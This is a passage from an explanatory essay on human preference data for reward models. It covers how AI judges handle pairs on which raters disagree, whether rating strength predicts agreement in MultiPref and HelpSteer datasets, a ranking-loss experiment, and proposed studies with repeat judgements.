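AI judges also often pick a winner where people disagree. Using a standard judging prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that a language model picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where raters' preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Where raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Developers who take fractional labels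 from an AI judge therefore can't assume that 0.7 reflects how people would vote.

### Whether stronger grades go with wider agreement

Grades and vote shares can diverge, as they would for the misspelled sky answer or when people disagree strongly about whether a chatbot should answer a risky question. In practice, it matters how often such cases occur in real preference data.

Raters disagree strongly fairly often. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. In HelpSteer2, these make up more than half of the diverging pairs. One rater's strong grade therefore doesn't guarantee that the next rater will agree, though it could still make agreement more likely.

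*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* used HelpSteer3 to measure the link between how strongly raters prefer a response and how often another rater agrees. It compared one held-out rater's vote with the average of the others' grades, on a scale from 1 to 3, in cases where the others all favoured the same response. When the average was at most 1.5, the held-out rater agreed with the others in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. When it was higher, the held-out rater agreed in all 3,929 cases. The difference between the lowest and highest groups was 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 4.3.

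Perfect agreement in almost 4,000 cases is suspicious, and the way Nvidia prepared the data may explain it. The audit's totals fit a dataset with exactly three votes on each eligible pair. If Nvidia filtered the grades as it had for HelpSteer2, it kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. A lone rater who found B slightly better, a grade of −1, could then remain in the data only if both other raters had given a 1, meaning A was slightly better. If either had given a 2, the grades would be three points apart and the pair would be dropped. Dissent could therefore appear only where the other two raters slightly preferred A, which is the only place the audit found any.

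The paper's secondary check fits this explanation, because raters were unanimous on every pair whose final label wasn't a tie. The link between grades and agreement may therefore come largely from how Nvidia selected the votes.

Kaufmann and colleagues compare the two signals in a different way, by training reward models on each. For two comparisons in which the winners lead by score gaps of s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the stronger preference, the ResponseRank loss is

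−ln [e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] − ln [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

The first term pushes the stronger preference's gap above the weaker one's, and both terms push the gaps above zero. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Any signal of preference strength can set the order of the comparisons, so Kaufmann and colleagues could try several on the same MultiPref data.

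Each experiment was repeated with 30 random splits, and the models were tested on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. When agreement among the four raters set the order, accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary result. When raters' own grades of "slight" or "clear" set the order, the gain was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because the time MultiPref recorded also included grading several qualities and writing justifications.

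Agreement and stated strength were therefore not interchangeable as training signals. But the comparison favoured agreement, which combined information from four people, while the stated grade came from one person and had only two levels. Averaging all four grades on each pair would be fairer. Kaufmann and colleagues also didn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares as fractional labels, so we can't tell how much of the 3.0 points came from the ranking loss and how much would come from using the votes in any form.

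### Data and experiments that would settle it

MultiPref is the most useful of these datasets for both questions. It has four votes on each pair, identifies the raters, allows ties, and records whether each preference was slight or clear. Nvidia originally released only combined labels for HelpSteer2 and left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues have since released individual judgements for both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the pairs Nvidia left out. HelpSteer3 includes individual grades, but these were probably selected for agreement. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data records only the winner. The votes on each MultiPref or HelpSteer2 pair come from different people, so neither dataset has the repeat judgements by the same person that would reveal persistent disagreement.

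Adding repeat judgments to MultiPref would take only about 5% more votes than the roughly 40,000 it already has. Developers could choose 2,000 pairs at random and, some weeks later, ask one of the original raters of each pair to judge it again, with the responses in a new random order. This would estimate how often raters reverse themselves to within about two percentage points, and the existing votes already show how often different raters disagree. If raters reversed themselves about as often as they disagreed with each other, wavering or slips would explain most of the disagreement. The reversal rate on pairs where one response is plainly better would put an upper limit on the rate of slips. If raters rarely reversed themselves, most of the disagreement would come from differences between people, and training a single policy to match the average would leave many of them with answers they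 don't want.

Averages could still hide differences between kinds of question. Raters might waver over the format of a list but hold firm views about refusals. With 2,000 repeats, developers could report results separately for each of Zhang and colleagues' main causes of disagreement, though less precisely for the rarer ones.

The existing MultiPref data allow a first test of what grades mean. For any two people who judged the same pair, the test compares how often the second agrees with the first when the first says "clearly better" and when the first says "slightly better". The calculation should include every pair, because removing contested ones can itself create a link between grade and agreement.

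A positive result would show that grades predict agreement on average, but developers would also need to know for which kinds of pair the two diverge. They could build four kinds of pair, in which the responses differ by a misspelling, a serious factual error, length, or whether the chatbot refuses a risky request. Ten raters would choose a response from each pair and grade how strongly they prefer it. If grades and vote shares are interchangeable, both should rank the four kinds in roughly the same order. If Whitfill and Slocum are right that choice frequency partly reflects how easy a difference is to see, the misspelled pairs will have high vote shares and low grades. If people hold strong and opposing views about refusals, those pairs will have vote shares near one half and high grades on both sides. Replacing grades with vote shares would then exaggerate the importance of the misspelling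 and make raters who disagree about refusals look indifferent.
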